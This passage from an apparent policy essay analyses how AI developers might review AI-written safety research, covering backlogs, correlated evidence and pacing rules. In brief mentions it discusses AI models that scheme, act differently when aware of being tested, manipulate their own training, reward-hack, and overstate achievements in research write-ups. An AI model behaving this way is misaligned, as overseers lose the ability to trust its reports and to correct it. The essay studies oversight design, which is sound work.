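A system can become more important after regulators have paid it little attention, as happened with MCAS, software that could push down the nose of Boeing's 737 Max. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing initially indicated that MCAS would not activate often, so the Federal Aviation Administration did not review it in detail. In 2016, Boeing made the software more powerful but did not submit documents describing the change. MCAS later contributed to two crashes that killed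 346 people.

The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, reports that the agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models, and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. Boeing also extended MCAS from extreme manoeuvres to normal flight at lower speeds. The agency's test pilots knew about the extension, and Boeing briefed some other staff, but knowledge within the agency was limited. Telling a few people about a change therefore does not ensure that anyone grades it again.

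The remedy is to grade a result again whenever staff put it to a new use. The dependency record described earlier can prompt this automatically. When someone cites a result in a training or release decision, software should check the highest level at which reviewers have approved it and block the decision if that level is too low. Mo also suggests flagging everything that depends on a piece of research when that research changes, which would cover cases like Boeing's.

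### How sound results can add up to a false conclusion

Reviewing results individually cannot ensure that the overall safety assessment is right, even if every result is graded correctly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that every piece of research can be correct, including about its own uncertainty, while the overall assessment is badly wrong. They imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten lose their value.

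The difference can be large, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the developer thinks, before reading the papers, there is a 20% chance the model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a finding that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. One paper lowers the odds to 1 to 8, and ten independent papers lower them to 1 to 4,096.

| What the ten papers are worth | Chance that the model is scheming |
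|---|---|
| 10 independent papers | 0.02% |
| 3.5 independent papers | 2% |
| 1 independent paper | 11% |

The middle row uses a figure from Hossain and colleagues. Their main panel of ten AI judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even though the correlation between the judges' errors was only 0.21. This is only a rough guide for papers, since the figure comes from judges, but even a modest overlap makes a large difference when someone multiplies many pieces of evidence together.

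Trusting each paper less because AI agents wrote it helps less than a cautious developer might expect. If the developer treats each finding as only 1.5 times as likely when the model is not scheming, but still regards the ten findings as independent, it will put the chance of scheming at 0.4%. That is far too low if the ten papers together provide only as much evidence as one.

Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of this overlap: copies of an agent share their training, human reviewers share biases, and researchers reuse methods and assumptions. Reuse may be easy to spot when two papers use the same technique but hard to spot when an assumption is so familiar that nobody writes it down. The overlap can also grow suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at the same time.

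Staff can also miss these errors when they ask whether a decision depends on a particular result. If they remove any one of the ten papers, their estimate rises only from 0.02% to 0.05%, and they would make the same decision. All ten papers can therefore avoid prior approval, even though the release depends on them together. Staff should also ask whether the decision would change if an assumption behind several papers were false. If it would, reviewers should examine that assumption as a separate result during prior approval.

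### Requiring approval for the combined assessment

The overall safety assessment should always need approval before a developer relies on it, even if reviewers have already approved every result in it. Reviewers would list the main assumptions and, for each one, set aside all the evidence that depends on it and see whether the rest still supports the decision. They would also check that the assessment uses each result only for the claim they approved.

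METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest what this would involve. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was also concerned that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment. The same problem could affect many tests at once.

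In its original review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion but considered the report's evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

METR was more confident both times because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. The public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and nobody had reported that it had automated research in a key field. Reviewers deciding before release would not have had this evidence. They might have waited for better evidence and delayed a model that METR judged to pose very little risk. Developers can make such delays less likely by giving reviewers an early draft, which leaves time for more tests before the planned release.

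Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could already request such a review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust can ask outsiders to examine the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August 2026 report. This power is much weaker than a requirement that the assessment be approved before a release.

Large bodies of research make the combined assessment harder to check. Asking an agent to choose the most important papers would shorten the reading, but reviewers would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much the new studies had preserved. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that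 record how the probability of one claim depends on others, but neither method can include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

If reviewing the assessment took as long as ten ordinary reviews, the invented developer's reviewers could still examine all 40 critical results, but would sample 50 of the others instead of 60. They would catch an average of 1.5 flaws in that sample instead of 1.8. Checking the judgement on which the release depends is worth missing an average of 0.3 more minor flaws.

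## What gets through when reviewers fall behind

With output growing by 10% a month, the invented developer produces about 8,550 results in its first year, and its reviewers examine 1,200 of them. About 430 of the 8,550 are flawed. The reviewers examine 60 of the flawed results and, with a 60% catch rate, identify 36 as flawed.

The reviewers would recognise 36 flaws under any of the schemes, because each scheme uses the same people for the same number of hours. The schemes differ in what happens to the 7,350 results that nobody examines.

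### Twelve months under each scheme

A gate that refuses by default keeps all 7,350 unreviewed results out of use. If reviewers take results in the order they arrive, in December they are still working on those from March, and a result submitted at the end of the year would wait more than six years. Only 24 flawed results get through, but about 7,000 sound ones (86% of all the sound work) go unused, including tests and monitors that would have made the next model safer.

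Suppose instead that the gate approves any result that reviewers have not decided on within ten days. The reviewers stop 36 flawed results before use, and 392 get through. At the earlier figure of $100,000 a day, holding the 7,350 unexamined results for ten days costs over $7 billion and gives the developer no protection. The operator could avoid most of that cost by choosing on the first day which results to examine and releasing the rest at once.

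Random audits leave the same 392 flawed results in use, but no result has to wait for review. The 36 flawed results that auditors catch were already in use, so the developer has to roll each one back.

Suppose an embedded team of about 28 people still examines 100 results a month, because its members spend the time they save by knowing the company's systems on other duties. Suppose also that they start with the decision-critical results and that the developer acts on three out of four objections. Over the year, the developer then corrects 27 flaws and uses nine results that a reviewer has told it are flawed. A team of six would examine about 256 results in the same period and get about six flaws corrected.

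For the three-level scheme, assume that a tenth of each month's results are decision-critical, that the developer grades results honestly, and that skimming notices takes no time. Reviewers examine the critical results first and use the remaining time for random samples. In the tenth month, 94 critical results arrive, which leaves time for six samples. In the eleventh month, 104 arrive and a queue begins to form.

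| Scheme | Results in use after a year | Results waiting | Flawed results in use | Flawed critical results in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, refusal by default | 1,164 | 7,354 | 24 | 2 |
| Gate, approval by default | 8,518 | 0 | 392 | 39 |
| Random audit | 8,518 | 0 | 392 | 39 |
| Embedded review | 8,527 | 0 | 401 | 24 |
| Three levels | 8,500 | 18 | 391 | 17 |

The three-level scheme leaves almost as many flawed results in use as random audits do, but fewer than half as many critical ones. Embedded reviewers do somewhat worse on critical results only because the developer can overrule them.

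The advantage of three levels doesn't last. Eighteen critical results are waiting for review at the end of the first year, and about 1,500, or 15 months of work, would be waiting at the end of the second. Random sampling would also have stopped in the eleventh month, so nobody would be checking whether the developer still graded its results honestly.

### How overload changes what people do

Studies of overloaded reviewers suggest that they become less careful over the year and that not everyone keeps following the rules. The table does not account for either problem.

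*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only one and a half times as many human reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

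The company's overall waiting times were misleading. The slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and that figure then fell because more changes bypassed the company's reviewers. For changes that received a written comment, the same measure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect slower damage. The result is less reassuring for safety research, where a flawed honesty test can keep producing plausible scores for years.

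Overload doesn't always reduce the number of reviews. In the public projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, the share of agents' pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for pull requests written by people.

Reviewers may also relax as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, and compared the earliest tenth of their reviews with the latest tenth. The approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of people's work in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient overall. The agents may have improved, and the study had no measure of code quality to rule this out. But the reviewers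 whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues think fits habit better than justified trust.

Spending less time on each review can also be a sensible response to a queue. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer under pressure does best by letting more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked and spending less effort even on the risky work that remains. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the share of errors caught falls as reviewers spend less effort. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a medical review article, cites an estimate that radiologists who read scans twice as fast are 25% more likely to miss something.

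If that held for the invented developer, reviewers who doubled their pace would miss 50% of flaws instead of 40%. They would examine 200 results a month and catch five flaws instead of three. They would catch more flaws by hurrying as long as their catch rate stayed above 30%. But reviewing research isn't much like reading a scan, because a reviewer in a hurry may stop rerunning experiments and would then miss nearly every flaw that only a rerun can reveal.

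**Deadlines** can push reviewers towards approval. In 1992 the US Congress tied some of the Food and Drug Administration's funding to meeting deadlines for reviewing new drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the agency was then about eight times as likely to approve an urgent drug in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. It also examined the later safety records of 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about seven times the others' odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, and about three times their odds of getting a new severe warning.

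This was not an experiment, and withdrawals are rare. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two studies that question how robust the evidence on deadlines is, but it found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. In a sample covering the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 19% of drugs in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects, and still more in years when December was unusually busy. Companies did not seem to time their applications to exploit the rush.

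Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried regulators approve drugs instead of rejecting them because everyone sees an approval at once, while the harm may take years to appear. A reviewer of safety research is in a similar position. If a refusal holds up a training run, the whole company knows the same day, but perhaps nobody will ever trace a bad model to one approval. Reviewers would probably be most rushed just before a release, when approving a flawed result does the most damage.

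**Exemptions** are another way to deal with a queue. The US standards agency NIST runs a public database of software vulnerabilities, and its analysts used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every entry. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," one of the agency's computer scientists said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

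In April, NIST (2026) announced several exemptions. Analysts would add details only to entries that met certain criteria. They would no longer routinely score a flaw's severity if the organisation that submitted it had already done so, and would reanalyse changed entries only if they knew the change mattered. The agency also moved the backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled".

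NIST handled this openly by publishing the criteria, labelling the entries it was skipping and letting users request an analysis. An overloaded review scheme could do much worse by granting exemptions one at a time to whoever complained most. But relying on the submitter's own score would again let developers grade their own results too leniently.

Finally, staff may stop submitting work. A researcher facing a six-year queue could mention a finding to colleagues instead, and they might act on it without anyone recording the decision. The evidence for this is weaker. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted an AI reviewer, people submitted more changes for a month and then fewer than in comparable projects. This pattern may be unrelated to waiting times.

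Agents, meanwhile, can write submissions with almost no human effort. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of code reviewers called low-effort AI-written changes from newcomers a problem, and 26% called them a major one. If prior approval is slow, the queue could therefore lose careful work from people who won't wait and fill up with weak work that its submitters don't mind leaving there.

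### How a missed flaw spreads

In the earlier dependency example, every result attracted one new dependent result a month. If each attracts b a month instead, the number that depend directly or indirectly on the original after n months is:

**(1 + b)ⁿ − 1**

| New dependent results per result each month (b) | After one month | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
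| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 63 |

Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 produces six times as many dependent results after half a year.

Agents that feed their own findings into the next round of research could raise the rate. Ding and colleagues identified nine research systems that run this loop by themselves. Only one of them checked its findings against an outside measurement as it went, and it was built before today's language models.

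Some results that depend on flawed work will still be sound. An agent that uses a flawed honesty test to tune a training method may happen to find a good method. Heavy use can also expose a flaw. If each dependent result has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that someone has noticed is about 13% with seven dependent results and 72% with 63, but researchers then have 63 results to recheck. If all the later work shares the flawed assumption, they may never notice.

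Labelling results "unreviewed" offers less protection as later results build on earlier ones. Over the year, reviewers examine 14% of the invented developer's results. If a new result builds on three earlier ones chosen at random, the chance that reviewers have examined all three is about 0.3%. Nearly every new result would then rest on something unreviewed, and staff would soon ignore the label. Software could instead show how many decisions depend on each unreviewed result, so reviewers could start with the results that affect the most decisions.

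### Signs that a scheme is failing

An operator can watch five numbers, but each can look healthy when the scheme is not.

| Sign | In the invented example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest waiting result | Three weeks after the first month and nine months after the twelfth, if the gate refuses by default | Stays low if results bypass the queue |
| Time spent on each review | 45 hours, or four if the same team tried to examine everything in the twelfth month | Looks high if it includes time spent waiting |
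| Refusal rate | 3% with a 60% catch rate, 1.5% with a 30% rate | Also falls if the research improves |
| Share of results examined | 25% in the first month, 9% in the twelfth | Ignores how thorough each review is |
| Time from first use to discovery of a flaw | At the highest rate of spread, seven dependent results after three months and 63 after six | Counts only the flaws that someone finds |

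Reviewers should record how long they work on a result, in minutes if they only skim it. The time between submission and decision is a poor substitute. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. They were probably starting reviews later and spending less time on them.

The refusal rate is also hard to interpret. If the catch rate fell by half, the invented developer's reviewers would refuse one or two results a month instead of three, which could easily be chance. Planted flaws give a clearer signal, because the reviewers would catch about six out of 20 instead of 12. They also help to distinguish tired reviewers from better research, because they stay equally hard to catch when the research improves.

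Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to track time to discovery and the rate of defects, separately for minor and severe defects. Its proposers accept that both numbers lag behind the problem, so neither gives an early warning. For earlier signals, they suggest using the logs of staff conversations with agents to measure how often and how long people inspect the agents' output. They warn that steady figures for inspection do not prove that anyone understands the work.

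### What the operator can do

The operator should decide beforehand which numbers will trigger a response, since every response will annoy someone. For the approval queue, a simple trigger is the approximate wait in months, which is the number of results waiting divided by the number reviewed each month. With 18 critical results waiting and 100 reviews a month, the wait is about five days. With a ten-day limit, the operator would have to act when 33 results were waiting.

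Some responses take little effort. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much of the agents' work, and having someone else check long unbroken runs of approvals. Cohen and colleagues suggest preventing a last-minute rush by either limiting how many drugs a regulator can approve in one month or holding the drugs it approves in busy periods for a second look. A developer could do something similar by accepting no new evidence for a release in the two weeks before it. Staff would then have to submit their results earlier or move the release.

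Adding AI reviewers does not always help. In the *Queue & AI* model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the total demand on people's time, including time spent repairing errors that slipped through. After their projects adopted an AI reviewer, maintainers in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* had 14% more comments to deal with on each change and 10% more changes to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that developers who used AI to review had overcome the problem of volume, although they thought it made their reviews faster and better.

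The operator can also send fewer results to prior approval. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer read. For safety research, the list of exempt results should be public, and auditors should draw extra samples from any newly exempt group.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses queues for reviewing AI output, shows that capping review hours protects the reviewers but does not by itself stop the backlog from growing. Routes around the queue can also back up. A gate that refuses by default should let the developer take every overdue case to a second reviewer, but that reviewer will then soon have a queue too.

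If none of this is enough, the remaining option is to slow the research. To keep the share examined at 25% without hiring anyone, the invented developer would have to stay at 400 results a month and give up about 3,750 results in the first year. It could instead let its agents experiment freely but rely on no more than 80 new decision-critical results a month, which would leave reviewers time for at least 20 random samples. This narrower limit would have no effect until the ninth month and would hold back only 78 results by the end of the year.

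In the second year the same limit would hold back about 1,700 critical results, so the developer would need to hire more reviewers or make fewer decisions that depend on new research, for example by training and releasing models less often. If no training run or release could go ahead until every result it relies on was approved, a review backlog would automatically slow training and releases, and the developer would have a reason to pay for more reviewers.

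## Whether gating safety research alone puts it at a disadvantage

Every scheme described so far checks only the developer's safety research. Capability research, which makes models better at tasks such as writing code or solving maths problems, could go straight into training while safety research waited for a reviewer.

One objection to gating safety research alone is that it slows down the wrong research. Safety methods would reach models later and cost more, because someone has to prepare each submission and answer the reviewers' questions. Researchers who like to see their work used might move to capability teams. Developers would also be tempted to relabel safety work as capability work. For example, a team with a method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks could avoid outside review by calling it a way to improve the model's programming.

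Automation makes the objection stronger. Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable systems, and another in which they help people handle such systems safely. If the first loop speeds up capability research while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour, Carlsmith expects disaster unless making AI safe turns out to need little work. A gate staffed by people would add a human bottleneck only to safety research.

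Delay may also matter more for safety work than for other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer during an 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top experts. The developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the model, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so the same work does more good if done early. A 30-day delay would take up about a twentieth of the 18 months.

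Nobody has measured how a gate affects the cost or staffing of safety research, but a hypothetical example can show how the delay works.

### A 30-day review in a fixed training schedule

Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and has agents running on it develop two methods for the next model. One method is meant to make the next model better at maths and the other to make it more honest. Both methods are ready on day 70. The developer settles the next model's training recipe on day 90, and the recipe for the model after that on day 210.

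The maths method gets into the recipe with 20 days to spare. The honesty method needs a 30-day approval, which ends on day 100, so it misses the recipe by 10 days and has to wait for the next one, which delays it by 120 days.

A method ready by day 60 would not have been delayed. If safety methods become ready at a steady rate throughout the 120-day cycle, a quarter of them miss the recipe they would otherwise have joined. The average delay across all methods is still 30 days, but only that quarter is delayed.

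Arriving late also puts the honesty method at a disadvantage because, by day 210, other teams have tuned their work around the maths method. If the honesty method interferes with it, staff will probably keep the one already in a working model.

But a review this long makes little sense for this use. With the figures used earlier, prior approval of a change to a training recipe justified a delay of about three days. If the developer only had to give three days' notice, it could use the honesty method from day 73. The objection is therefore strong against a slow gate that covers every safety result, but much weaker against one that covers only the few results a release depends on.

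### Why safety results need more checking

The best reason for treating the two kinds of research differently is that a wrong safety result can do more harm. If the maths method doesn't work, the developer has wasted some computing and the next model is no better at maths. But a developer who wrongly believes the honesty method works may trust the model too much and release it after dropping a monitoring check.

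Capability research can be dangerous too, but mainly when it succeeds. A reviewer who checked it for errors would mostly help the developer build stronger models sooner.

Capability researchers also tend to find out sooner when they are wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a single number that measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be, and they can usually see from it when a new method has failed to improve pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and to be honest and harmless, so a good loss is not evidence that a model is honest.

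Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Much capability research is "number-go-up" work, which people judge by whether a clear score improved. A lot of alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Alignment research also includes conceptual questions, on which Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

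Capability research has these problems too. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the models overstated their achievements in their write-ups. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that difficulties in judging AI's work can also slow the automation of capability research. Companies want to automate many kinds of valuable work, so they should put a lot of effort into solving these difficulties.

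Carlsmith also gives reasons not to take too much comfort. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm. Automation of science in general may come too late, after faster capability research has used up much of the time alignment researchers needed. And a scheming model could make its work harder to judge in some fields than in others.

These differences are a good reason to check safety results more carefully, but they don't remove the disadvantage. If anything, they add to it, because research with quick, clear feedback would move faster even if safety research weren't gated.

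Another reply is that a gate on use does not restrict the research itself. In the example, the agents can start on another honesty method on day 70 without waiting for the reviewers. But a safety team that misses a training run also misses the chance to learn whether its method works at full scale, and the best method from Anthropic's April experiment did not work at that scale.

Carlsmith mentions a looser arrangement, in which automated safety research continues while people evaluate the output and step in only if they find a problem. Embedded reviewers could work this way. Carlsmith also hopes agents will do a lot of experimental work on evaluation, such as testing ways for people to judge research with AI's help. Slow prior approval for that work would delay the tools reviewers most need.

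### Slowing capability research instead

A rule could restrict capability research but not safety research. IFP, a US think tank, suggests in a report defining "pacing" along these lines. Once automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest activities to wider use of existing AI, or to research that makes further automation safer. IFP adds that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A company that voluntarily gated its safety research might face that disadvantage if its rivals did not gate theirs.

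In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period after a developer trains a significantly more capable model. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says that during this period the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

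Both versions restrict only capability research. Staff could immediately use a new model to improve monitoring, look for signs of deceit or develop methods for making models honest. If a new model came out every 120 days, safety researchers would have a better model than capability researchers 12% of the time under Anthropic's rule and 50% to 75% of the time under the proposed law.

The overall delay to AI progress would be modest. Lifland estimated it with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

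| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Both estimates come from the same group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

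Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They contrast this delay with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

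In the example, a 14-day wait would move the maths method from day 70 to day 84, in time for the day-90 recipe. The honesty method, with its 30-day review, would still miss that recipe. A 60-day wait would move the maths method to day 130, so both methods would join the recipe on day 210. But if an older model could develop the maths method almost as quickly, even the longer wait might not keep the method out of the earlier recipe.

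Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though that is probably a slight underestimate. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the pause helped the company move more staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that slowing capability work can free people for safety work even when it barely delays AI progress.

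A cap on computing, such as the 15% limit that Larsen and Dean expect to gain about a year, would slow capability research more. In one of their illustrations of a slightly looser limit, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while other research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the remaining freed computing goes to customers.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and suggests minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. It also describes a much stricter waiting period, in which AI research could use only models trained at least nine months earlier. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Safety researchers would then also have to use the older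 models.

Gan examines who should give up computing for extra safety research. In the baseline scenario, taking computing from customers, and taking more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. But capability research becomes the better source in the model once its share of computing exceeds about 64%. One leading developer's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. The 75% is an assumption of the scenario, not a forecast.

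Gan also finds that committing in advance to a fixed share for safety costs little, unless safety research also advances capability.

### Research that is both

Safety research often advances capability too. Agents in Anthropic's August study worked on ten failures, including reward hacking. A model that stops exploiting loopholes is safer and also completes more of the tasks people give it. The April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision measured how well a strong model learned from a weak teacher, so a developer could also use a successful method to train stronger models on cheap, unreliable data.

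Tools cause the same difficulty. Goodfire's study of models' internal activity is meant to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. A better monitor for agents could let a company safely run more of them with fewer interruptions, which would speed up all of its research.

Some researchers seek out this overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post aimed partly at capability researchers, describes the incentives for working on projects that advance both and outlines possible areas for such work.

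The AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably mix safety and capability work, and expects regulators to have great difficulty separating the two because companies know far more about their own research. When it models the effect of its minimum shares, it assumes that the 25% of computing spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research, doubling the 5% the company was allowed.

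*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition used in a cap. Limiting the listed activities must substantially slow AI progress, it must do so even if companies adapt to avoid the label, for example by redescribing their projects, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify an activity.

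Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use their remaining computing to improve safety. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for anyone to identify exactly which work will improve capability. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they don't much mind how the definition treats work that uses little computing. Larsen and Dean similarly count any computing that improves capability, even if it also improves safety.

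This is a reasonable choice for a cap, but it would work badly alongside a gate on safety research. The reward-hacking method would use up part of the company's allowance because the cap counts it as capability research, and it would also have to wait for a reviewer because the gate counts it as safety research. Work that makes models both safer and more useful would face both restrictions, even though companies have more reason to adopt it than to adopt safety work that makes their products worse.

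### Removing the disadvantage

The table shows how several rules affect the two methods in the example. Both methods are ready on day 70 unless a rule slows the work. Recipes close on days 90 and 210.

| Rule | Maths method joins | Honesty method joins |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day approval for safety only | Day 90 | Day 210 |
| 30-day approval for any change to training | Day 210 | Day 210 |
| Three days' notice for any change to training | Day 90 | Day 90 |
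| Safety approval guaranteed within 10 days | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Cap that cuts capability computing by 70%, with 30-day approval for safety | Day 210 | Day 210 |

Applying the same gate to every result that changes a training run would remove most of the reason to relabel safety work. But with a 30-day review, it would put the two methods on equal terms only by making both late. The wider gate would also bring in far more submissions. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the July sample week. If safety also produced 6% of results, reviewers would receive about 17 times as many submissions, and their queue would become unmanageable even sooner.

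Three days' notice for every change to training is more practical. Reviewers would check whether the maths method could spoil the safety evidence, for instance by making the model's reasoning harder to read or by including training data similar to the safety tests. They would not need to check that the method works, since the developer will find that out.

Whatever the team had called the honesty method, the developer would still need full approval before citing it as evidence that the model is safe. That need not delay training. A 30-day review of the claim could run from day 70 to day 100. Training would have begun by then, but the release decision would still be to come.

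**A guaranteed review time for safety work** would suit any scheme that required approval before training. In the example, a guarantee of 20 days or less would have been enough. A 10-day guarantee would cut the share of safety methods that miss their recipe from 25% to 8%. But reviewers can keep such a promise only if they have time to spare. If they don't, drug regulators' experience with deadlines suggests that they may approve work too readily. The developer could also reserve a place in the recipe for a method under review, as long as it tested the recipe with and without that method.

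**A compute cap that spares safety research** would reduce the advantage of capability research, though it would not shorten reviews. In Gan's model, halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71% of its former speed. By the same formula, a 70% cut would slow it to about 55%, so the maths method would take until day 128. The developer might well then postpone its training recipe, giving the honesty method time to get into it.

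A cap on capability research gives companies the opposite incentive, to label capability research as "safety" so that the limit doesn't apply. Larsen and Dean propose having auditors verify the company's figures and publishing descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company classed as non-capability work. A waiting period needs similar checks. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on computers that nobody was effectively monitoring.

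The AI Futures Project suggests getting around the problem of classifying research by requiring companies to publish the results of all work done with their safety allocation, and most of the code. A company that used the allocation for capability research would pay for all the computing and share the benefits with its competitors. The allocation would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and would rise if the arrangement worked.

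Publication would also give outside reviewers material they would otherwise have to request. But companies might then keep their production code out of safety experiments to protect their secrets, which would make the results less relevant to the models they release.

elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has longer-term benefits. If a cap and a safety gate applied together, the developer should have to give each project one label for both purposes. Calling a project "safety" to escape the cap would then bring it under the gate, and calling it "capability" to escape the gate would count its compute against the cap.

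A capability limit could also depend directly on safety research. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A company would then need safety research to build its next model, so it would have a strong reason to fund that research and assign good people to it.

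The company would also have a strong reason to believe any result that appeared to meet the milestone. Westover expects commercial pressure to affect safety cases in much the same way. Such a limit would therefore make it more necessary for outsiders to approve the safety results that decide whether the milestone has been met, even though it would remove much of the disadvantage that approval creates.
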